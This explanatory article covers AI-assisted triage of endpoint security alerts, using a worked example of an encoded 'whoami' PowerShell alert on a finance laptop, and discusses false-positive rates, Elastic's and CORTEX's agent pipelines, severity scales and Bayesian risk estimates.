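# AI-Assisted Triage of Security Alerts on Managed Devices

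## What is a security alert on a managed device, and what does triage decide?

Most sizeable organisations manage their laptops, phones and servers from a central console. Security software on those devices records activity and raises an alert when it matches a detection rule or a statistical model. An alert does not establish that anyone has attacked the device, so somebody has to read it and either close it or pass it on for investigation. Security teams call this first decision triage. People used to do nearly all of this work, but they increasingly share it with an AI assistant, a system built on a large language model that reads the alert, may search for further evidence and may propose or carry out a response. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of 250 security leaders and practitioners already run AI in their security operations. Kohgadai works for Prophet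 Security, which sells such an assistant.

### From the laptop to the queue

An alert passes through several systems before a person sees it. Administrators use a device management system, such as Microsoft Intune, to configure, lock, update or erase the organisation's devices, and to run a script on hundreds of them at once. The system also stores the list of devices and the settings each should have. A separate product, endpoint detection and response (EDR), does most of the attack detection. EDR software records which programs start on a device, what started them and what they connect to. It raises alerts and can act on the device, for instance by cutting it off from the network.

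EDR alerts usually go to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, a searchable store of logs and alerts from many systems, where rules can link an event on one device with events elsewhere. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that works through the resulting queue. In *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025) describe how SOCs usually divide this work. Tier-1 analysts, often junior, take the first look at each alert, tier-2 analysts investigate what tier 1 passes on, and tier-3 analysts handle major incidents and look for attacks that nobody has reported.

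Take a managed laptop in a finance department. A program on it starts PowerShell, a command tool that comes with Windows, and hands it a command in encoded form. The EDR software records the event, a rule for encoded commands matches, and the EDR product creates an alert and forwards it to the SIEM. A tier-1 analyst then finds this in the queue:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 14:07 |
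| Device | FIN-LT-042 (managed laptop, finance department) |
| User | j.marsh |
| Process | powershell.exe |
| Command line | powershell.exe -EncodedCommand dwBoAG8AYQBtAGkA |
| Parent process | cmd.exe |
| Rule | PowerShell started with an encoded command |
| Severity | Medium |
| Action taken | None |

The laptop is invented, but the alert's fields are realistic. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) list command line, parent process, hostname, user and severity among the fields of the alerts they collected from working SOCs.

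The information in the table is not enough to tell whether this is an attack. Administrators encode commands to avoid problems with quotation marks and special characters, while attackers do it to make commands harder to read. The parent process, cmd.exe, is the ordinary Windows command prompt, so the table shows that a command prompt launched PowerShell, but not who or what launched the command prompt. Decoding the sixteen characters would help, though a harmless-looking command can still be one step of an attack.

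The analyst would also benefit from knowing whether an administrator pushed a script to the finance laptops at about 14:07. That record is in the device management system, which the analyst may not have open. According to Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026), which summarises a survey of 300 security professionals by the research firm Omdia, only about 59% of tools send their data to the SIEM, and analysts move between 10.9 consoles on average. Sometimes another team has the information but hasn't shared it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) quotes an analyst whose SOC saw a sudden flood of ICMP traffic, the kind of message that the "ping" tool sends. The networking team, who sat at the next desks, didn't know why either. The cause was a new security tool that somebody had deployed without telling the SOC.

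### What triage decides

Triage either dismisses an alert, closing it as needing no further work, or escalates it to a person for investigation. The correct choice depends on whether an attack caused the alert (a true positive) or no attack took place (a false positive).

Many false positives are benign triggers, where the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity was legitimate. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a rule that flags vulnerable versions of Java, which fires correctly and constantly because many companies knowingly run old versions. The same analyst described a customer who sells a type of table called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale sets off an alert for a database attack. The SOC cannot switch the rule off because it also detects real attacks, which it cannot distinguish from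 sales. This rule is crude, and whether to call its false positives benign triggers is partly a judgment call. Wei and colleagues give their system four labels for alerts that need no action: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed rule, faulty data, and too little evidence to tell. The last label matters for the finance laptop because an analyst who cannot explain an alert still has to do something with it.

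To see how to measure the quality of triage, suppose a SOC triages 1,000 alerts, of which 20 relate to an attack.

| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-related | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not attack-related | 72 | 908 | 980 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are attack-related, here 18 of 90, or 20%. Recall is the share of attack-related alerts that the SOC escalates, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-negative rate is the share of attack-related alerts that the SOC dismisses, here 2 of 20, or 10%. Recall and the false-negative rate always add up to 100%. All 980 alerts in the second row are false positives of the detection software, whether triage escalates or dismisses them.

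When attacks are this rare, the proportion of correct decisions is a poor measure of how well a system triages alerts. A system that dismissed all 1,000 alerts would be right 98% of the time but would miss every attack. In the table, 908 of the 910 dismissals are correct (99.8%), but the two wrong ones are a tenth of all attack-related alerts.

The false-negative rate also covers only attacks that raised an alert. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, compared one SOC's network alerts with its forensic reports on 11 successful attacks and found that network alerts could not have detected 4 of them, so better triage would not have helped with those 4.

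### How many alerts arrive

Alert volumes vary widely. The Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 IT and security practitioners in North America for Crogl, a company that sells AI for security operations. CIO Dive reported that the average enterprise in the survey received 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. Techzine reported that in another survey, the daily number fell from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, with 63% of alerts still unaddressed. Kohgadai gives a mean close to 1,000 but a median of only about 100, because a few very large organisations pull the mean up. The other averages may well be skewed in the same way, in which case a typical SOC sees far fewer alerts than they suggest.

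Yang and colleagues counted alerts from logs rather than relying on estimates. They studied the nine-member SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois. Its network monitoring raised about 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, which is too many for people to read one by one.

### How many of them are false

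The most repeated figure, 99%, comes from the title of a small qualitative study by Alahmadi and colleagues. Twenty practitioners answered an online questionnaire, and the researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. They recruited participants through senior contacts, not at random, and did not claim statistical significance.

The 99% figure comes from one lead analyst at a firm that monitors other companies' networks, who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded from all the interviews that most such alarms were benign triggers, and they cautioned against reading the 99% as a measurement of how well the technology works. Among the questionnaire respondents who gave numbers, one put real threats at 1 in every 100 alerts investigated, which agrees with the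 lead analyst. Another found 50 in every 200 to be legitimate, which would make 75% false.

Industry surveys give a much lower range, 40 to 45%. Wei and colleagues cite both ranges and do not try to reconcile them. One of their two sources for the lower range is Orca Security's *2022 Cloud Security Alert Fatigue Report* (2022), a vendor's survey of 813 IT decision makers about alerts from public cloud services. In it, 43% of respondents said that more than 40% of their alerts were false, which does not give an average. Only a tenth of the respondents were ordinary staff and the rest were managers and executives, so probably few of them spend their days triaging alerts. The survey also found that 81% of respondents put the false share above 20%, but Security Magazine's headline, *One fifth of cybersecurity alerts are false positives*, presented that lower bound as the actual share.

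The other source is a survey that the research firm ESG ran for Fastly, which sells web security. It covers tools that protect websites and the interfaces between programs, and appears to be the survey reported in *Reaching the Tipping Point of Web Application and API Security* (Grady and DeMattia, 2021). The newest figures of this kind are Microsoft's, from the Omdia survey, in which an estimated 46% of alerts are false positives and 42% go uninvestigated. Because so many alerts are never investigated, any figure for the share that are false positives is partly a guess.

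Much of the gap between 99% and 45% comes from different definitions of a false alert. In the logs they analysed, Yang and colleagues tied only 0.01% of alerts to successful attacks, at least 27% to failed attempts, and 49% to benign triggers. If only a successful break-in counts as real, 99.99% of the alerts were false. If failed attempts also count as real, at most 73% were false. If only benign triggers count as false, the share is 49%, which is close to the industry surveys.

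The false-positive share also depends on how a SOC writes its rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour create significantly more work for analysts, although rule writers favour them for their wider coverage. Rules that do not distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones had the same effect, as did rules without throttling, which limits how often a rule can repeat its alert. Two SOCs facing the same attackers could therefore report very different false-positive shares.

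None of these figures comes from counting alerts on laptops. Yang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to EDR, and their SOC protects an unusually open research network. False alarms probably make up a large share of EDR alerts on managed devices in most organisations, but these sources do not support a precise number.

### Two different errors

Suppose the PowerShell command on the finance laptop was part of an attack and the analyst dismissed the alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. The attacker then continues until a later action raises another alert that someone reads correctly. If the command was harmless and the analyst escalated the alert, a second person spends time finding that out and corrects the mistake.

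An analyst who wrongly dismisses one alert may still catch the intrusion through another. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a database server at the supercomputing centre, and the scanning and password guessing that followed set off roughly 1,100 network alerts, according to counts from Yang and colleagues. An analyst could have misjudged most of them and still caught the intrusion. A quieter attacker might set off only one alert, and the finance laptop has produced only one so far.

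Wrong escalations add up, and a long run of false alarms can make the people who receive them sceptical of later alerts. In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a newly bought detection tool had flagged the malware and that Target's SOC in Bangalore had escalated the alert to its counterpart in Minneapolis, which took no action. They suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the new tool's alerts. If so, the first stage of triage worked and the second failed. Commercial pressure also leads to more escalations. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks told the researchers that they raise doubtful alerts to the customer because they fear being blamed for leaving one out.

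Many alerts get no decision, which in practice has the same effect as dismissing them without a reason. Organisations in Kohgadai's survey left about 28% of their alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. Forty percent had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to investigate its alerts. The alerts a disabled rule would have produced are not counted, so neither precision nor recall reflects their loss.

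### Triage before language models

SOCs automated parts of this work long before they had language models. Much of the effort went into improving detection rules. Analysts adjusted thresholds to what was normal in their network and wrote SIEM rules that raise an alarm only when several events occur together. For the remaining alarms, they wrote playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures for each type of alert. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run playbooks as scripts that look up an address, open a ticket or block a connection. Since 2020, the supercomputing centre has used a script to automatically block the internet addresses behind some of its alerts in real time. Target's detection tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this choice common, since SOCs that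 see many false alarms do not trust software to act on them.

Other systems learned from data. Wei and colleagues describe one, AACT, that imitates analysts' earlier decisions, closing alerts that look benign and escalating critical ones. Such systems can cut the workload considerably, but they need a large, well-kept history and can do badly on patterns missing from it.

Anyone can read a fixed rule and predict its results, including where it will fail. Wei and colleagues kept some fixed rules in their language-model system. Its PowerShell procedure escalates an alert only if the code appears malicious and the user has administrator rights. If j.marsh has an ordinary account, that procedure alone would not escalate the alert from the finance laptop, even if the command were malicious.

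Tsegai and colleagues see a more general limit in the older methods, which fix in advance what evidence the system will examine. A script can check whether an administrator pushed a command to the finance laptops at 14:07 only if its author thought of that step and connected the two systems. Otherwise it finishes its list of checks and returns an answer without resolving that question. A language model with search tools can in principle identify the missing evidence and choose the next search itself.

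## How does an AI assistant work out what an alert means?

The assistant interprets the alert from the finance laptop in six steps. It reads the alert's fields, decodes any hidden content, forms rival explanations, searches for evidence that distinguishes them, reaches a verdict, and states what remains unknown. An assistant that went straight from decoding to a verdict would probably dismiss this alert.

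### Reading the fields and decoding the command

According to the alert's fields, a command prompt started PowerShell under j.marsh's account at 14:07. The severity label, Medium, is less informative than it seems because it came with the rule and reflects the rule author's view of encoded commands in general. Vendors' views of these commands differ. Palo Alto Networks' *PowerShell runs suspicious base64-encoded commands* rates a similar alert as low, and Splunk's *Malicious PowerShell Process* warns that its rule will produce false positives from legitimate scripts, administrators and applications.

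The encoded-command option, according to Microsoft's *about PowerShell exe*, takes a command in Base64, which represents any sequence of bytes using 64 printable characters. The text underneath is in UTF-16, which stores each ordinary letter as two bytes, the second of them zero. Every four Base64 characters stand for three bytes, so the sixteen characters on the laptop unpack as follows:

| Encoded characters | Bytes (hexadecimal) | Text |
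|---|---|---|
| dwBo | 77 00 68 | w, first half of h |
| AG8A | 00 6F 00 | second half of h, o |
| YQBt | 61 00 6D | a, first half of m |
| AGkA | 00 69 00 | second half of m, i |

The command is "whoami". The assistant should run a tool to decode such strings, because a language model that decodes from memory can get a character wrong, particularly in a long command. One fixed line of PowerShell, given in Microsoft's *PowerShell –EncodedCommand and Round-Trips*, is enough. Fixed code can still miss some commands. For example, KQL Search's *Security Alert Encoded Powershell* is a log query that finds and decodes such commands in Microsoft's alerts. It matches only strings of more than 20 characters, so it would skip the laptop's 16-character string.

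Without options, whoami prints the current domain and user name, according to Microsoft. Elastic's *Whoami Process Activity* explains that attackers commonly run it to find out which account they have reached and what privileges they hold. An earlier version of the page notes that scripts and automation tools also run it, but that use by "non-engineers and ordinary users is unusual". A finance employee is an ordinary user, which makes the alert a little more suspicious. It would still be normal for an inventory script to run whoami on a finance laptop, so decoding the command does not show whether an attacker ran it.

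### Rival explanations and the searches that separate them

At least three explanations fit so far. The IT department may have pushed an inventory script that records who uses each laptop. An intruder may have run code on the laptop and wanted to know whose account it was using. Or the company may have hired testers to imitate an intruder. Any of these would produce an encoded whoami, so the assistant needs searches whose results would differ between them.

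| Search | Inventory script | Intruder | Authorised test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What started the command prompt? | Management software or a scheduled task | Often a document or a browser | Same as an intruder | Word |
| Where did the document come from? | No document | Often email | Often email | Email attachment |
| Does a change ticket match? | Usually | No | Perhaps | No match |
| Did the laptop connect anywhere afterwards? | To company servers | Often to an outside address | Often to the testers' server | No records |

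The first result is the most informative. Management software does not normally run its scripts through Word, so the inventory explanation is now very unlikely. *Encoded PowerShell Detection*, from the training company CyberDefenders, lists Word among the parent processes that make encoded PowerShell highly suspicious. It also advises analysts to look beyond the decoded text, because the parent process and network behaviour are often more conclusive. Still, Word starting a command prompt does not prove an attack. Some finance spreadsheets and documents contain macros, which are small programs inside the file, and a legitimate macro could do the same. The assistant should add that to its list of explanations.

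The email attachment is weak evidence by itself because finance staff routinely open emailed documents. But it shows how an outsider could have reached the laptop, and it gives the assistant more to search for, such as earlier messages from the sender and other recipients of this one. It is also slight evidence against an in-house macro, which would more likely have come from a shared folder.

The missing change ticket is good evidence against authorised work if the organisation's administrators record every change, but very weak evidence if they often skip the paperwork. A ticket may also exist under the name of a group of laptops, in which case a search for FIN-LT-042 would not find it.

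The empty network search is the easiest result to misread. The laptop may have made no connections, or the records may have arrived late or never reached the SIEM, or the search may have used the wrong device name or time zone. The assistant can test this by searching for any network record from the laptop in the same hour. A laptop in normal use produces plenty of them, so if that search is also empty, the problem is probably in the logging or the query. Researchers have found that AI systems miss real attacks when they treat an empty search as reassurance.

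If the second search finds ordinary traffic but none from PowerShell, that is slight evidence against an intruder. It is only slight because whoami needs no network connection, and an intruder could connect later or through another program. TSTS's *A PowerShell Malware Case Study* describes an intrusion in which disguised PowerShell code contacted outside servers and ran whoami to list the user's groups. The attack also created a fake Microsoft Edge shortcut that launched more hidden PowerShell. An investigator who looked only at the whoami command would have missed most of the evidence that the case was serious.

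### What the logs rarely hold

None of the four searches can distinguish an intruder from an authorised tester, because a good test leaves the same traces as an attack. Logs record what an account did, but they rarely show whether anyone had given permission, what the purpose was, or whether the account's owner was at the keyboard. Even if the device management system showed that an administrator had pushed a script at 14:07, this would establish only that someone had used the administrator's account, which could have been an intruder with a stolen password.

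Other business systems hold some of the missing context. The security team at Elastic, which sells search and security software, gives its AI agents data from the company's personnel system. According to Elastic, the data shows whether a user joined in the last 90 days, is due to leave in the next 90, or works in a department with elevated risk, such as the help desk. Only people know the rest, so the assistant has to ask them. Elastic's report template has a line where the agent names what to look at or whom to ask to confirm the activity.

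A useful question goes to the person most likely to know the answer and gives the device, the time and the action. For the finance laptop, there are three such questions:

- For the head of security: "Was anyone authorised to run a security test against finance staff on Tuesday afternoon?"
- For the IT department: "Does any finance document or template start a command prompt?"
- For j.marsh: "What did you open in Word shortly before 14:07 on Tuesday, and were you expecting it?"

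"Was this you?" is a worse question, because a busy person may say yes without thinking. Somebody should ask j.marsh by phone or in person, because an intruder who controls the laptop could answer a chat message in j.marsh's name. Even if j.marsh was expecting the document, it may not be safe, since attackers can reply from a real supplier's hacked mailbox. If nobody answers, the assistant should leave the question open and not count silence as permission.

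### The verdict and the report

The assistant should escalate the finance laptop. The evidence does not prove an attack, but the innocent explanations that remain, a security test and a legitimate macro, both need a person to confirm them. A good report would keep what the assistant observed apart from what it inferred and what it could not establish:

> I recommend escalating this alert for investigation. On Tuesday at 14:07, Word started a command prompt on FIN-LT-042 under j.marsh's account, and the command prompt started PowerShell with an encoded command. The command decodes to "whoami", which prints the current user's name. The document open in Word came from an email attachment. The document probably started the command, and an attacker may have sent the document. An authorised security test or a legitimate macro could leave the same records, but an inventory script is very unlikely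 because such scripts do not normally run through Word. No change ticket matches, but some authorised work has no ticket, and nobody has confirmed whether a security test was under way. A search for network connections from 14:07 to 15:07 returned no records, but nobody has checked whether the laptop was sending network records then, so it may have made connections that the search could not find. The next steps are to ask the head of security about tests, ask IT about macros, phone j.marsh about the attachment, and check the laptop's network logging.

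An analyst who disagrees with the inference can still use the observations. A bare verdict would be quicker to produce, but analysts could not check it. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to systems that output only a label. Long explanations, however, take more time and computing. Zhao and colleagues trained models on reasoning cut to the three to five most decisive points, and they report accuracy 4.1 percentage points higher than with full-length reasoning.

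### Elastic: queries first, then agents

Elastic's security team sends every alert through a fixed workflow before any analyst opens it. The team uses a query instead of a language model for any check that a query can resolve. Queries are faster, give the same answer every time and incur no model fees, and anyone can inspect them afterwards. A language model's output may contain invented facts or follow different reasoning on two runs, and hostile text in the logs can manipulate the model.

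The engineers who write Elastic's detection rules tag each rule with the checks that should run when it fires. For alerts that involve an internet address, the workflow runs up to 16 queries to check whether the address belongs to the company's known infrastructure. One query searches records from Okta, the service that handles staff logins, for a low-risk login from the same address in the previous 24 hours. If it finds one, the workflow closes the alert without calling a model or opening a case.

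This works only if the query checks the specific concern behind the alert. One of Elastic's tags closes an alert when the company's records show that the device is a managed corporate device. That makes sense when the concern is an unfamiliar device. If an engineer put the same tag on the rule for encoded PowerShell, the workflow would close the finance laptop's alert at once, because FIN-LT-042 is a managed device. Elastic acknowledges that the design depends on engineers keeping the tags up to date.

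Alerts that survive the queries go through four further stages:

1. The workflow gathers background from more than 20 data sources. These include the user's logins over the past 7 days, other alerts for the same user or device over the past 72 hours, and recent cases with matching details.
2. An initial triage agent reads this material and gives a verdict (true or false positive), an assessment (malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign) and a confidence level (high or low). The workflow closes the alert only if the verdict is a high-confidence false positive. Otherwise it opens a case.
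3. The workflow picks specialised agents according to the alert's fields. The finance laptop would go to the Windows forensics agent. The macOS equivalent has 120 seconds to trace the chain of processes and look for files and connections, and its instructions forbid any judgment about whether the activity is malicious.
4. A final review agent reads the whole case and writes the verdict, a timeline and recommended actions. Again, the workflow closes the case if the verdict is a high-confidence false positive.

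Elastic has specialist agents gather the facts and a separate agent reach the verdict, so that one specialist's interpretation does not bias the final decision. This final agent can consult Elastic's published threat research, but it cannot search the logs. If a specialist never checked whether a laptop was sending network records, the final agent can report that the check is missing but cannot run it.

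Elastic reports that an investigation that took an analyst 30 minutes now takes under 3, and that the initial agent typically closes a false positive within a minute. These are the company's figures for its own product, and they measure only speed. In a later post, Elastic reports accuracy as the share of cases in which the agents' verdicts matched the analysts' closure reasons. That share was about 60% at first, and analysts stopped reading the summaries. It rose to 92% after the team gave the agents each rule's investigation guide, the personnel data and the closure reasons from 30 days of past cases on the same rule.

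The 92% agreement may partly reflect deference to the AI, because analysts can see its verdict when they choose a closure reason and can close a case as "AI Correct" with one click in the chat program Slack. One of the agents is also instructed to treat analysts' past closure reasons as the truth, so an analyst's wrong dismissal could become a reason to dismiss the next alert of the same kind.

### How much freedom the agent gets

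Elastic has taken away much of its agents' freedom to choose the next search. Jewitt explains why in *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*. He sent four macOS alerts to two agents, one that followed a written method and one that chose from 14 sets of instructions as it went along.

| Average per alert | Written method | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 4 | 12 |
| Time | 41 seconds | 148 seconds |
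| Cost | $0.23 | $1.65 |
| Runs that traced the parent processes | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The last row matters most for the finance laptop, where an agent that didn't trace the parent processes would not have found Word. Jewitt acknowledges that four alerts are very few. He recommends the free-choice agent for investigations that an analyst steers. For automatic triage of a Windows alert, he puts the cost at $0.69 with specialised agents and $3.42 with the single free-choice agent.

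A written method can also shorten an investigation. One of Elastic's forensics agents used to make 14 to 19 model calls per alert because it always found something else to check. Elastic gave it three named steps and told it to deliver a verdict after them without pursuing its remaining hypotheses. This reduced the number of calls to 7 to 9. One of the steps is to trace a single hop of process ancestry, which on the finance laptop might reach only the command prompt. Elastic advises checking output quality after such a change and loosening the list of steps if quality drops.

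### CORTEX: several agents and a published test

CORTEX, the research system that Wei and colleagues built, also divides the work among agents. An orchestrator manages the process. A behaviour analysis agent matches the alert to one or more workflows, such as those for unusual logins, new user accounts or command-line activity. Evidence agents then query logs and user or device records, following a set procedure for each workflow. A reasoning agent combines the results into a report. If any one workflow turns up grounds to escalate, the whole alert goes to a person.

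Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from working SOCs, with names and addresses replaced. The full dataset holds several thousand investigations across ten scenarios, covering cloud accounts, file sharing and alerts from individual devices. Each investigation includes the original alert, the analyst's steps and search results, and the final decision. The researchers compared CORTEX with a single model that saw only the alert and with a single model that could also use the search tools.

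| | Single model, alert only | Single model with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for alerts needing action | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Reported false-positive rate | 29.8% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Average tool calls | 0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Median time per alert | 28 seconds | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. CORTEX did better than the single model with tools on both measures of quality, but it took more than three times as long and used nearly six times as many tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of running a model.

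The results do not show how many of the alerts that needed action CORTEX missed, which is the most important question. Wei and colleagues do not report recall separately, and an F1 of 0.78 is compatible with any recall from 64% to 100%, so CORTEX could have missed anywhere from none of these alerts to more than a third. The definition of the false-positive rate is also unclear. They compute it on "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", which, read literally, would mean alerts that the system wrongly dismissed. They also do not give the size of the test set. CORTEX had a calibrated procedure for each workflow, while the single models had instructions and examples, so the improvement may come more from the procedures than from the number of agents.

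The finance laptop is an example of how much depends on those procedures. In the PowerShell workflow that Wei and colleagues publish, an agent judges whether the code is malicious from the alert's fields alone. The laptop's alert fields include whoami and a command prompt, but not Word, the program that opened the command prompt. The agent would probably judge the code harmless, and the workflow would not escalate the alert. Their general-purpose workflow would suit this alert better because it allows a log search and can return "requires additional info", but it handles only alerts that match no specific workflow.

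### An assistant inside the management console

Some vendors now build the assistant into the device management system. ManageEngine sells one for its Endpoint Central console as part of an EDR add-on. The only description is the vendor's own, *Triage Every EDR Alert With Intelligence*, which includes no test results. The assistant picks up each alert automatically and gathers threat intelligence, the user's history, the device's behaviour and the outcomes of earlier triage. It then maps the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recommends a next step with its reasoning. It also opens a help-desk ticket for critical events, but analysts keep control of containment and repair.

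An assistant in this position could have an advantage with the finance laptop, because the same console records any script that administrators pushed. But ManageEngine does not list those records among the agent's sources, so a buyer would need to ask whether the agent can search them.

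## How should severity and impact be estimated?

The report on the finance laptop recommends escalation but doesn't specify how soon an investigator should look or whether to disconnect the laptop from the network in the meantime. Both decisions depend on the alert's severity, meaning how urgently it needs attention given the likelihood of an attack and the harm an attack could do. Security products also use the word "severity", or a number that looks like a severity rating, for several other things.

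### Four things that people call severity

| Label or number | What it describes | Finance laptop |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's severity label | The kind of activity that the rule matches | Medium |
| CVSS score | A flaw in a piece of software | None, as the alert names no flaw |
| The assistant's confidence | How likely its verdict is to be right | Not stated |
| Harm to the organisation | What an attack would cost | Unknown until somebody asks |

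Microsoft's *Alerts queue* defines four severity labels for its EDR product, Defender for Endpoint. Medium covers behaviour after a break-in that might be the work of an advanced attacker, such as a suspicious file running. Low covers common malware and hacking tools, and its examples include "running exploration commands". Whoami is an exploration command, so the finance laptop's alert could reasonably carry either label. Microsoft's antivirus product uses a different scale, which rates malware by the risk to one device, while the EDR label also takes account of the risk to the organisation. If the antivirus software stops a dangerous program before it infects the device, the EDR alert is only Informational, because nothing was damaged. An assistant that treats the two scales as the same will badly misjudge some alerts.

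The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an American non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns the system. In version 4.0, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 and above Critical. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". The base score reflects a flaw's innate characteristics. Users can refine it with threat metrics, which change with events outside the flaw, and environmental metrics, which describe the flaw's effect on a particular organisation. If they add neither, the score is calculated using the worst case for both, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification. The American government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes only base assessments. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* says its staff rate a flaw 10.0 if the vendor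 has published no details, so a 10.0 can mean that a flaw is extremely dangerous or that little is known about it.

A malicious macro needs no software flaw, because Word runs macros as a normal feature. The laptop may also have an unrelated, unpatched flaw with a severity score of 9.8. The assistant can mention that flaw as something an intruder could use next, but should not treat it as evidence of an attack.

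Tsegai and colleagues describe an alert about a successful email login. The detection software rated the alert's severity 3 out of 15. One AI agent proposed, with a confidence of 0.95, that the login was an attack. A second objected that the records contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and a third correctly dismissed the alert with a confidence of 0.90. Neither the severity rating nor the two confidence values indicate how much damage a real intruder could have done in that mailbox.

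**Harm to the organisation.** The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a system for scoring incidents that have already been discovered. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list its eight attributes, which include the effect on services, the information lost and the difficulty of recovery. According to *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, the system converts the answer for each attribute into a number and takes a weighted average to give a score from 0 to 100. The priority levels measure harm to the country. An incident reaches High only if it is likely to have a demonstrable effect on matters such as public safety, national security or the economy, so a theft that ruined a small company could rank near the bottom. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* recommends that organisations adapt the options and values to their own needs. A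 company that borrows the method should also check the individual answers, because an average can hide one very bad answer among several mild ones.

Some products combine all of this into one score. Microsoft now gives each incident, a group of related alerts, a priority score from 0 to 100, because analysts often face many alerts with the same severity label. *Introducing AI-powered incident prioritization in Microsoft Defender* (agharib, Freitas and Magenheim, 2026) lists the inputs, which include the importance of the affected devices and any link to ransomware. Scores above 85 appear in red and scores below 15 in grey. The score ranks incidents and is not the probability of an attack, although the post writes these limits as percentages. Zhao and colleagues' triage system gives each alert one risk label from Low to Critical, and they report 94.2% accuracy. Their reference labels come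 from existing security data converted to a common scale, so the figure measures agreement with those labels, not with the harm that followed.

Habibzadeh and colleagues describe triage as assessing an alert's validity and its potential impact, among other things. These two need separate estimates because different evidence bears on each. A single score that combines them is convenient for sorting a queue, but a minor problem that is probably real can get the same score as a disaster that probably isn't.

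### Likelihood: from 1% to 17%

Suppose the SOC has looked back at its past alerts from the encoded-PowerShell rule and found that 1 in 100 came from an attack. Suppose also that Word had started the chain of programs 20 times as often in the attacks as in the other alerts. Both figures are invented. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how common the evidence is in attacks ÷ how common it is otherwise)

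One attack in 100 alerts means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 20 gives 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20 ÷ (20 + 99), or about 17%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Out of 10,000 alerts from this rule, 100 are attacks and 9,900 are harmless. If Word started the chain in 40% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless alerts, that makes 40 attacks and 198 harmless alerts. An analyst who opened all 238 would find an attack in about one in six. Word starting the chain is strong evidence of an attack, but most alerts with this feature are still harmless because harmless alerts are so much more common overall.

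Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but its ratio should reflect only what the earlier evidence didn't already show. The document on the finance laptop arrived by email. Suppose email attachments are 10 times as common in attacks as in other alerts. Multiplying the odds by 10 would give 200 to 99, or 67%, but this counts much of the same evidence twice, since attacks that start in Word usually arrive by email anyway. The ratio should instead come from alerts where Word started the chain. If attachments are only twice as common in attacks within that group, the odds are 40 to 99, or 29%. A language model that lists suspicious facts and becomes more confident with each one can easily double-count evidence in this way.

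### Impact: what to ask

The assistant can find some of the answers in the device management system and the SIEM, but people have to supply the rest. For the finance laptop, the answers might be as follows.

| Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| What does the device hold? | Suppliers' bank details and part of the payroll |
| Whose account is on it? | An employee who can prepare payments but not approve them |
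| What can it reach? | The finance team's shared folders and the accounting system |
| Is harm spreading? | No similar alerts from other devices so far |
| What would stopping it interrupt? | One person's work for an afternoon |

CISA's definitions help in judging the answers. They place activity on an ordinary workstation at level 2 of 7, and activity on an administrator's workstation or on the servers that control everybody's accounts at level 3. The same whoami command would therefore deserve more concern on an IT administrator's laptop than on an ordinary workstation. The recovery scale runs from incidents that existing staff can fix in a predictable time to those that nobody can reverse, such as the publication of sensitive data.

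The assistant should leave any disruption from a response out of the loss estimate, because the attack doesn't cause it. The assistant should consider that disruption later, when it compares actions.

To weigh a loss against a cost, both have to be expressed in money. Most intrusions on a laptop like this would probably cost little, and a few would be very expensive. If 9 in 10 cost 10,000 and the tenth costs 910,000, the average is 100,000, so an estimate based on the typical case would be ten times too low. The relevant loss is the one that the action would avert, which excludes anything the attacker has already taken.

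### When an action is worth its cost

An action costs *C* whether or not there is an attack. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of an attack and *L* is the loss the action would avert. The action is therefore worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C* ÷ *L*. The following figures are invented and assume that each action would avert a loss of 100,000.

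| Action | Cost | Worth taking above | At 17%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews the alert | 50 | 0.05% | Yes |
| Isolate a laptop | 2,000 | 2% | Yes |
| Isolate a critical server | 50,000 | 50% | No |

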